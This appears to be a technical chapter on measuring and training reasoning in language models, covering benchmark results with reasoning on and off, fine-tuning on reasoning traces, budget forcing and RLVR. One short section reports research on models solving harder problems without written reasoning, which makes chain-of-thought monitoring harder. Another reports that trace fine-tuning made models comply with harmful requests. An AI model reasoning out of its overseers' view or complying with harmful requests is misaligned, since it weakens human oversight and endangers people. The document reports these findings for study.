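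Reasoning can still be useful when prompting for it adds little. In the sum over reasoning texts, the prompt changes only p(r | q), the probability of writing each text r. An older model might often write no reasoning, so the prompt moved a lot of probability from the empty text to useful chains. A reasoning model writes a chain with or without the prompt, so asking it to think step by step barely changes the distribution. Switching its reasoning off forces r to be empty, which can change the answer.

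The switch is therefore the more informative comparison for current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on tasks that are easy for people, such as sorting a list, following a rule about letters, or counting the mugs in a picture. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four close variants of one task. Every model answered each prompt six times without tools.

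The reported scores are ordinary accuracy and a much stricter score, labeled "consistency" in the table, which is the probability that a model gets all four variants right four times each. Thought tokens are the tokens a model spends on reasoning before its visible reply.

| Model and reasoning setting | Average thought tokens | Accuracy (pass@1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, minimal | 0 | 37.9% | 0.9% |
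| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, low | 840 | 58.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 3,094 | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, minimal | 0 | 55.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, low | 1,000 | 81.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, high | 3,473 | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, low | 0 | 88.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 1,838 | 94.1% | 76.6% |

Disabling reasoning lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy by almost 29 points, and a low reasoning setting recovered 26 of them. Argon, a much stronger model, lost 5.4 points.

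The same changes look larger in the consistency column because it requires 16 correct answers in a row. If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy would manage this 44% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy 72% of the time. A gain from reasoning on this benchmark is therefore ambiguous unless the score is specified, since Argon's gain is 5.4 points on one score and 19.9 on the other.

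Turning off a model's thinking switch does not guarantee a direct answer. Kelly and colleagues did not forbid models to show their working in the visible reply, and some did, so the scores with reasoning off may be higher than true direct-answer scores. In Greenblatt's test on competition problems, where Opus 4.5 had to reply with the answer alone, the gap between scores with and without reasoning was 45 points, though those problems were also harder.

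The amount of reasoning at the "low" setting also varies by model. GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 14 thought tokens at low, and its consistency was 18 points lower than at its highest setting. Gemini 4 Neon used 787 at low and lost no consistency. The comparison for Astra is therefore between almost no reasoning and some, while for Neon it is between some and a great deal. Providers count these tokens differently, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 31 points even though it used 752 at low, so the amount of reasoning explains only part of the variation.

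### Which tasks gain in reasoning models

Tasks rank in largely the same order in this newer comparison as they did in the 2024 ranking. The first two columns of figures below give Argon's consistency without and with thought tokens. The last column gives the average gain from low to highest effort across 18 models.

| Category | Argon, 0 thought tokens | Argon, high | Average gain, 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
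| Mathematical and algorithmic | 47.8% | 87.0% | 23.2 points |
| Reasoning and language | 52.8% | 88.9% | 17.5 points |
| Spatial and positional | 53.3% | 71.6% | 14.7 points |
| Vision | 66.9% | 66.7% | 3.8 points |

Logical deduction gained the most of any subcategory, at 29.7 points, followed by tasks that required obeying awkward constraints. Tasks outside mathematics and logic now gain too. Commonsense and physical reasoning rose by 13.8 points, and pragmatic reasoning, which covers sarcasm and implied meaning, rose by 10.7.

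Training may have taught reasoning models to make better use of written steps on such questions. Sprague and colleagues had left open whether models trained more heavily to reason would gain outside mathematics. The result may also come from the benchmark itself, since the consistency score magnifies small improvements, only seven families of prompts belong to these two subcategories, and the designers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. The result justifies repeating the comparison on non-mathematical tasks, but it doesn't establish that those tasks now gain substantially from written reasoning.

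### Pictures

Vision is the clear exception. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors, and it raised consistency on object counting by an average of 1.9 points. Human testers did best on the vision prompts, so the tasks were not simply too hard to read.

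A chain of thought works on what the model has already extracted from the picture. If the model sees four mugs where there are five, it can reason at length and still count four. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of body movement and behaviour seen from a first-person viewpoint, gives similar results. Reasoning improved most models' scores on questions about motion, which often involve counting movements the model has observed. On questions about the position of the body, the most perceptual part of the test, most models' scores barely changed or got worse.

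Reasoning can help with images. Gemini 3.6 Flash's consistency on vision tasks doubled from 14.9% with no thought tokens to 30.5% at the low setting, then was 29.2% at the high setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% at low effort to 55.7% at maximum. Some visual questions include a step after perception, such as ordering the colours the model has found, and a model may also use its reasoning to go back over parts of an image. However, eight of the 18 models had a lower vision score at the highest setting than at the low setting.

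### When reasoning lowers the score

Gemini 4 Hydrogen had the largest of those eight drops. Its consistency on vision tasks fell from 62.1% at low effort to 47.9% at the highest, while its average use of thought tokens over the whole benchmark rose from about 600 to nearly 14,000. On mathematical and algorithmic tasks, the same increase in effort raised its consistency from 85.5% to 93.3%. These effects almost cancelled out in the overall score, which went from 70.2% to 68.9%, so a tester who looked only at that score would have concluded that extra reasoning made no difference.

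The drop may be partly chance. It is the worst result among 18 models and amounts to about 7 of the 51 vision families, and the confidence interval for the higher setting runs from 34.9% to 60.6%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, showed a similar pattern. With more reasoning, it gained 7 points on mathematical tasks but lost 7 on vision tasks and 11 on spatial tasks.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, a 2024 study, looked for harm more systematically, starting from tasks that psychologists have found people do worse when they deliberate. It reports that chain-of-thought prompting lowered models' performance on three such kinds of task: implicit statistical learning (picking up regularities that are hard to put into words), visual recognition, and classification where the pattern has exceptions. On tasks where verbal thinking helps people, the prompting left performance unchanged or improved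 it.

Written reasoning could hurt performance in the case with exceptions if the model writes down a simple rule and then applies it to items that break it. The model would then lose information it would have used if it had answered immediately. Face recognition may be similar, because a written description preserves only part of what was in the picture.

Other losses are unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. A model can reach its token budget before it answers, as the small Qwen model did when it looped. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its output limit on only 2% of attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*, but this affected almost 15% of the task families. Small models also sometimes reported the wrong answer after reasoning correctly. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model made an error in a simple procedure on text, and in 42 of them the model derived the right result step by step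 and then wrote down a different one.

Because of losses like these, a tester should also run the model with little or no reasoning, particularly on perceptual tasks, and compare the results by category.

### Harder problems without written steps

Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests, including some of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. The tests rate difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates for people, and the model itself may answer in seconds.

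Pretraining is part of the cause. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also help. If that holds, direct-answer scores will keep rising as base models improve, regardless of changes in reasoning training.

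One consequence is that gains measured in points will shrink on any fixed test. A model that scores 90% by direct answer can gain at most 10 points from reasoning. The share of errors removed is a useful second measure:

share of errors removed = (score with reasoning − score without) / (100 − score without).

For Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, this is about 83%. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy rose by 2.9 points, from 94.9% at low effort to 97.8% at the highest, which removed 57% of its errors. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained ten times as many points between no thought tokens and the high setting, which removed 64% of its errors. The two models started from different amounts of reasoning, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Even so, a small gain when accuracy is already high is poor evidence that a model has stopped benefiting from written reasoning, because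 a harder test might show a large gain.

The direct answer has also become a worse stand-in for "no reasoning". When models could do only a few dependent steps in their layers, the gain from written reasoning came close to measuring what reasoning contributed. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing has clearly done a lot of work internally, so the gain now measures only what writing adds. A gain close to zero may mean that the task needs little reasoning, or that the model can do all of the reasoning without writing it down.

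Sprague and colleagues' ranking of tasks is therefore a better guide to which tasks written reasoning will help than to how much it will help them. Mathematics and logic still gain the most, but the problems that need written steps are getting longer and harder, and the gain measured on one model is a poor guide to the gain on its successor.

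## How fine-tuning on reasoning traces works

Fine-tuning could teach even small models to reason in writing, although step-by-step prompting did not help them in 2022. The training examples are reasoning traces, each a recorded chain of thought with its answer.

### From a pool of problems to a trained model

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 reasoning traces. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, about half of them from one large collection of mathematics problems, and had a Google reasoning model write a trace and an answer for each. They then removed questions with broken formatting and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they drew 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these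 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. To keep the test separate from the training data, they had also removed training questions that shared a run of eight words with a test question.

Most teams also discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues left them in, and their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of their 1,000 traces correct.

Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, give the standard loss for this method. With q for the problem, r for the trace, a for the answer and θ for the weights, it is

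L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(r, a | q) = −Σ [log p_θ(r | q) + log p_θ(a | q, r)],

where the sum runs over all the training examples. In words, take the probability that the model would write exactly this trace and this answer after this problem, take its logarithm, reverse the sign, and add up the results. The model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm for a whole text is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model found least likely.

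The two terms correspond to the two factors in the sum over reasoning texts. Training makes traces like those in the examples more likely and makes the recorded answer more likely after such a trace. A trace may contain thousands of tokens and the answer only a few, so nearly all of the loss comes from the trace.

The loss rewards the model for imitating the examples, whether or not each step is true, so the model also learns the faults that the examples share. If the examples contain no reasoning, the model learns to leave reasoning out.

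### Traces written by people

Early researchers paid people to write out reasoning, which is too expensive to repeat for every new kind of problem. Ready-made solutions are cheaper, but they can be poor training data.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B-Base on different solutions to the same roughly 20,000 mathematics questions. They tested each copy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 hard problems for high-school students.

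| Solutions in the training data | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% |
| A model's final write-up, without its reasoning | 17.0% |
| The same write-up with the long reasoning before it | 66.0% |

Human solutions are typically short, and some of these skipped steps. Complete step-by-step write-ups with verified answers barely helped either (third row), so skipped steps were not the main problem. The write-ups left out the search that came before them, including the false starts and checks.

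### Traces from the model's own correct attempts

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way to get traces without a human author or a better model. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model M, a set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples. It starts with M as the current model and repeats these steps:

1. Prompt the current model with the worked examples, and have it write a trace and an answer for every problem.
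2. Keep the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a trace again. Keep the new trace if it reaches that answer, and delete the hint from the record.
4. Fine-tune the original model M on all the traces kept in this round. The result becomes the current model.
5. Stop when accuracy no longer rises.

Without the hints in step 3, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, the model would learn nothing from the problems it fails, and it would stop improving once it solved no new ones. Step 4 restarts from M each time to limit overfitting.

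The STaR paper applied the loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. A version of GPT-3 thirty times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone.

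The filter in step 2 checks only the answer, so on multiple-choice tests it also keeps traces that reach the right answer by guessing. Suppose that 40% of a model's traces are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the other 60% are guesses. With five options, the filter keeps all the sound traces and a fifth of the rest, so 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12), or 77%, of the training set is sound. With yes-or-no questions, the figure is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 57%. Zelikman and colleagues cite such questions as a limitation of the method. They also found that the starting model must already be able to solve some problems, and that GPT-2 could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

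STaR remains a standard point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as the main iterative baseline and warns that STaR's gains in accuracy often come with much worse calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Traces from a stronger model

In the other common approach, a form of distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes the traces and a weaker one (the student) learns from them. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, prompted a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with "Let's think step by step", kept the responses with correct answers, and fine-tuned much smaller models on them. They called the method Fine-tune-CoT. The table shows results for a student with 6.7 billion parameters on MultiArith word problems and on CommonsenseQA.

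| Method | MultiArith | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Student, step-by-step instruction | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Student, worked examples in the prompt | 10.0% | 24.7% |
| Student, fine-tuned on answers alone | 15.0% | 76.2% |
| Student, fine-tuned on one trace per problem | 33.3% | 56.8% |
| Student, fine-tuned on up to 64 traces per problem | 53.3% | not run |
| Teacher, step-by-step instruction | 78.9% | 61.8% |

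On arithmetic, fine-tuning the student model on reasoning traces worked far better than prompting it, and using several different traces for each problem worked better still. A tester who had only prompted the student would have estimated its score at 10%, less than a fifth of its score after fine-tuning.

On CommonsenseQA, fine-tuning on answers alone beat fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning traces by almost 20 points. The teacher got only 61.8% of the questions right, so its reasoning was less reliable for training than the correct answers. This fits the finding that written reasoning adds little on commonsense questions, though STaR beat answers-only training on the same benchmark with a different student. Fine-tuning on answers alone takes little extra work and is a useful control, because it separates the effect of the traces from the effect of practice on the task.

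Ho and colleagues also found that, on a task about dates, 27.6% of the teacher responses that passed their filter had the right answer but faulty reasoning. Many of their datasets were built from templates, so a random split put near-copies of the training questions into the test set. When they split the data by template instead, the students kept a meaningful part of their gains.

By 2025 the teachers were themselves reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. *s1* reports that the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. Users could also see R1's full reasoning, so anyone could collect traces from it.

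### Results from a thousand examples

In early 2025, three teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and showed that far fewer examples could produce large gains. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) narrowed tens of millions of problems to 817 hard ones and chose solutions with clear steps and frequent checking, some written by people and many by reasoning models. For *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 17,000 traces from R1. MATH500, in the last column, is a set of 500 competition problems.

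| Study | Examples | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | 16.5% → 57.1% | 79.4% → 94.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 92.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 17,000 | 16.7% → 56.7% | 84.8% → 90.8% |

For comparison, o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, scored 44.6% on AIME 2024.

The "before" scores for AIME differ by ten points, or three of the exam's 30 problems, although the model is the same. The teams also used different test settings, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain, but a gain of seven to twelve problems is too large for the settings to explain.

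The choice of training examples strongly affected the score. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random from their filtered pool, the model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024. When they selected examples only to cover subjects evenly, it scored 26.7%, no better than before training. Training on the full set of 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000, and took 56 times the computing time. Ye and colleagues compared sets of 500 problems of different difficulty, with R1 writing all the solutions. Training on past AIME problems instead of easy ones raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points.

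Fine-tuning on a large set of poor examples can make a model worse. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection with short solutions. The model's AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%, and its MATH500 score fell by 20 points.

Ye's and Muennighoff's teams both think such small sets succeed because the model could already reason in this way and only needed to be shown when to do it. As evidence, Ye's team fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size, pretrained on less and poorer mathematical data, on their 817 examples, and it scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024.

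Fine-tuning also doesn't have to change the whole model. Li and colleagues got similar results with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters, in this case fewer than 5% of the total. This lets testers with modest equipment use the method.

### Lengthening or cutting off the reasoning

A model trained on long traces ends its reasoning by writing a special marker, then gives its answer. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a simple way to override when the reasoning ends, which they call budget forcing. To cut the reasoning off, the software inserts the marker as soon as the model has used its token budget, and the model then gives the best answer it has. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

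In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the added "Wait", it reread the word and counted three. On AIME 2024, forcing the model to continue raised its score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gain levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word may matter slightly, since adding "Wait" twice gained one problem while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" gained none, but a difference of one problem could easily be chance.

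Stating a token limit in the prompt worked badly because the model could not count its own tokens. Budget forcing kept the model to the limit every time. A later version, s1.1, was trained on traces from R1 instead of the Google traces. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the team combined budget forcing with majority voting across several sizes of Qwen model.

### What more data adds

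The results with 1,000 examples all come from a fairly large student model. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used students with 7 billion parameters and reported four generations of training data.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
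| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 after training on the first of these sets, while the smaller student scored 14.3%. A thousand good examples may be enough for a strong model, but a tester who used so few on a small model could badly underestimate what it can do.

The last generation had a fifth more examples than the one before and scored almost 15 points higher on AIME 2025, but by then the team had also changed the sources of questions and the teacher. To find out which choices mattered, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 smaller experiments, each using 31,600 examples and varying one stage of the pipeline. Collecting several answers per question from the teacher helped, as it had for Ho and colleagues. Drawing questions from the one or two best sources worked better than mixing many.

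QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, was the best teacher. Models fine-tuned on its traces did better than those fine-tuned on R1's, although R1 itself scored higher on the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had found that better reasoners made better teachers, but they compared versions of a single model, GPT-3. When teachers differ in style, their own scores are a less reliable guide to how well they teach.

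In one of the headline comparisons in *OpenThoughts*, Guha and colleagues report that their final model beat DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by 20.5 points (53.7% to 33.2%) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. But in *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same DeepSeek model at 53.5%, which would leave almost no difference. The two teams' AIME 2024 scores for the DeepSeek model are only 2.5 points apart, so they probably used the same model but not the same GPQA test.

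### Which parts of a trace matter

Li and colleagues damaged traces in various ways, trained a copy of the model on each version, and compared the copies' average scores on four mathematics benchmarks. They started from 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that all end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
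| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% |

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and its content hardly does. Most of the table supports this conclusion. False numbers and wrong answers lowered the score by a few points, while shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain. Removing words such as "wait" and "but" lowered the score by only about 3 points, so the model was not just learning verbal habits.

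The row with all digits replaced shows that content matters to some extent, and the training loss may explain why the collapse is so sudden. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the 70%) and each wrong digit 7% of the time, so the right digit is still by far the most likely. If all the digits are random, each has a probability of 10%, and the model learns to write arithmetic unrelated to the problem.

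The good result from training on traces with wrong answers casts doubt on the filtering step. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of discarding bad answers, and none gave a significant improvement. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, training on only the 421 correct traces gave lower scores than training on all 1,000, though the smaller number of examples could also explain this. Filtering by answer tends to remove the hardest problems, where long and careful reasoning is most useful to imitate.

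Filtering still seems worthwhile when the model that writes the traces is weak. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts from GPT-J produced more right answers with bad reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. A strong model's failed attempt probably contains many sound steps and one mistake, whereas an attempt in which GPT-J reached the right answer by luck may contain no sound steps.

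Traces may not have to be complete either. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces with the middle removed. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the s1.1 traces, this gave an average of 75.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 73.5% for full traces and 71.8% for the end alone. The advantage over full traces was small, between 0.6 and 1.7 points, but it appeared in all four combinations of model and dataset they tried. When they removed parts of a trace from the input of a model they had not fine-tuned, removing the middle changed its answer the least.

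This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose student models got worse when steps were missing. The results probably differ because the two studies removed different steps. Li and colleagues deleted steps throughout the trace, which left repeated gaps in the reasoning. Hwang and colleagues made a single cut in the part where reasoning models tend to repeat checks and follow detours, and their main method removed only about 20% of the tokens.

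Ren and colleagues tested structure in another way, using traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The traces contain a lot of trial, error and backtracking but almost no mathematical knowledge. Training on them raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7%. The score of a weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%, which suggests that learning to search helps only when the model already has enough mathematical knowledge.

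### The model's own traces or a teacher's

Fan and colleagues tried to make reasoning models more concise. For each of 1,000 problems, they had the reasoning model write a trace and cut it into episodes. They then gave an ordinary instruction-following model the first few episodes and noted how many it needed to reach the right answer. They trained the reasoning model on just those episodes, or on the full trace if the other model never succeeded. This shortened its reasoning by about a third on average.

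They also ran the method with traces from R1 instead of the model's own. The table shows how many problems out of 30 were solved on AIME 2025 and on HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest.

| Training | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 12 |
| Hint Tuning, the model's own traces | 15 | 16 |
| Hint Tuning, traces from R1 | 13 | 8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on external traces | 14 | 15 |

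Fan and colleagues conclude that a model learns better from its own traces, because training on a teacher's traces makes it match the teacher's notation and level of detail as well as change its reasoning. The comparison between the second and third rows supports this, mainly because of the HMMT results. But the evidence is weak, because ordinary fine-tuning on external traces came within one problem of the best method on both tests.

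The first row is more important for capability estimates. Every kind of fine-tuning in the table made this model solve at least seven fewer problems on AIME 2025. It was already a reasoning model, and all three methods shortened its reasoning.

Fine-tuning on the same 1,000 s1.1 traces had opposite effects on two reasoning models. It lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.3% to 51.4%, but raised the score of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model from 51.6% to 57.2%. The Qwen model's responses shrank from about 19,700 tokens to 11,900, while the DeepSeek model's stayed at about 12,700. One likely reason is that the DeepSeek model had already been trained on R1's outputs, so more traces from R1 matched its existing style, whereas they moved the Qwen model away from its own longer style.

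### How fine-tuning can lower the score

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from reasoning in writing. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with a short explanation but no reasoning trace. Most datasets for adapting a model to a new subject have this format, and a tester trying to improve a model's chemistry before an evaluation might well use one.

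After training, Qwen3-8B wrote no valid (complete and non-empty) traces on chemistry questions, though its chemistry score kept rising. The harm appeared on GSM8K, which was not part of the training. The model wrote a valid trace for 60% of GSM8K problems and got 80% right overall. It got 98% right when it wrote a valid trace, which implies only about (80 − 0.6 × 98) / 0.4 = 53% when it did not. Some of that gap may arise because the model failed to write a valid trace more often on harder problems, but it could evidently still reason well when it did reason.

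The default training format for Qwen3-8B puts an empty reasoning section before each answer. The loss includes the tokens of that section, so training makes the model more likely to open its reasoning and close it at once, just as it would make a good chain more likely. The simplest remedy is to leave those tokens out of the loss, which is called loss masking. With masking, Qwen3-8B kept a high rate of valid traces on GSM8K and still improved at chemistry.

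No single remedy worked for every model. Llama-R1-8B did better when the examples included an empty section than when they had none, but Qwen3-8B did worse. For Olmo-3-7B, training on a teacher's traces was the worst option, and the model then produced valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems. It usually failed by starting a trace and never finishing it.

Stopping training too soon can also give a misleading estimate of what a model can do. Ren and colleagues followed models through eight passes over the data and found that scores often fell before they rose, especially on subjects outside the training set. While scores were falling, the models wrote very long responses that moved from one unproductive idea to the next. Later their responses grew shorter and more accurate. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, and a single pass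 over 20,000 gave 48.0%. The smallest model they trained, with 1.7 billion parameters, never recovered properly. It learned to write long responses, but its score on every benchmark either rose only slightly or fell.

Some effects of fine-tuning are unrelated to skill. Training on the same mathematical traces made Ren and colleagues' models more likely to answer harmful requests, often after reasoning that the purpose might be educational. A higher score on a test of dangerous knowledge after such training could therefore reflect only fewer refusals.

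A failed fine-tune lowers the capability estimate only if the tester reports the fine-tuned model's score and omits the original's. Testers can guard against this by running both models on the same problems, and by saving several versions during training and choosing between them on problems outside the final test. Twist and colleagues recommend reporting how often the model produced a complete trace next to its accuracy. On GSM8K, a tester could have seen from that figure that Qwen3-8B's 80% came from missing reasoning and that the lost accuracy could probably be recovered.

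## Whether reasoning training reveals an ability or adds one

Training on reasoning traces raised several models' AIME scores by more than 30 points, but it also changed the models. The new score estimates the original model's capability only if training brought out an ability the original already had. If training added the ability, a tester who relies on the new score will overestimate what the original can do. The distinction matters less when the weights are public, because anyone can then do the same training.

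A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so training hardly ever makes an impossible chain of thought possible. It is more useful to ask how often the original model would have produced a sound solution. Training that raises the success rate from one in 50 attempts to almost every attempt has mostly revealed an ability, but if the original model would have needed a billion attempts, it is more natural to say that training added one. Where to draw the line between these cases is a matter of choice, and researchers' dispute is partly about that choice.

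Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives the model no solutions to copy.

### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, using a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each training step went as follows:

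1. Draw 128 problems with known answers.
2. Have the current model write eight attempts at each problem.
3. Have a program check each final answer, and give a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is not.
4. Compare each attempt's reward with the rewards of the whole group of eight.
5. Adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The next stage starts from the adjusted model. Zhang and colleagues used the version after 460 training steps, which they chose by its accuracy on held-out problems.

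Step 4 follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for this kind of training. It gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is the attempt's own reward. Suppose that two of the eight attempts are right, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to 2.65, so training pushes hardest towards rare successes. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

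If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. They also give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, for a model that solves the problem with probability p:

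1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 99% at p = 0.5, 15% at p = 0.02, and less than one in a thousand at p = 0.0001. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can therefore strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, which is a reason to expect it to reveal abilities rather than add them. This is not conclusive, because the model changes at every training step, and a solution that was out of reach at the start may come within reach after 200 steps of practice on easier problems.

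Some of what the model learns has little to do with mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' run, the share of attempts with no valid final answer fell from 41% at the start to under 3% by the end. The median attempt grew from 521 tokens to 3,917. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50–54% after about 150. Accuracy improved so quickly that much of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers and put them in the right format.

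### Counting problems solved within k attempts

Researchers compare the original model with the reasoning-trained one by pass@k, because accuracy on a single attempt cannot show whether the original model would have succeeded with more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over the problems in a test.

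Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. The usual remedy is to run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts, one of them correct, and k = 5, it is 126 / 252, so the estimate is 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

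Pass@1 and pass@256 can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve each problem 2% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99% |
| Trained model | (90% + 0%) / 2 = 45% | (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model does better with 35 or more attempts. In this example, training made one success reliable but eliminated the other.

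### The evidence that training reveals

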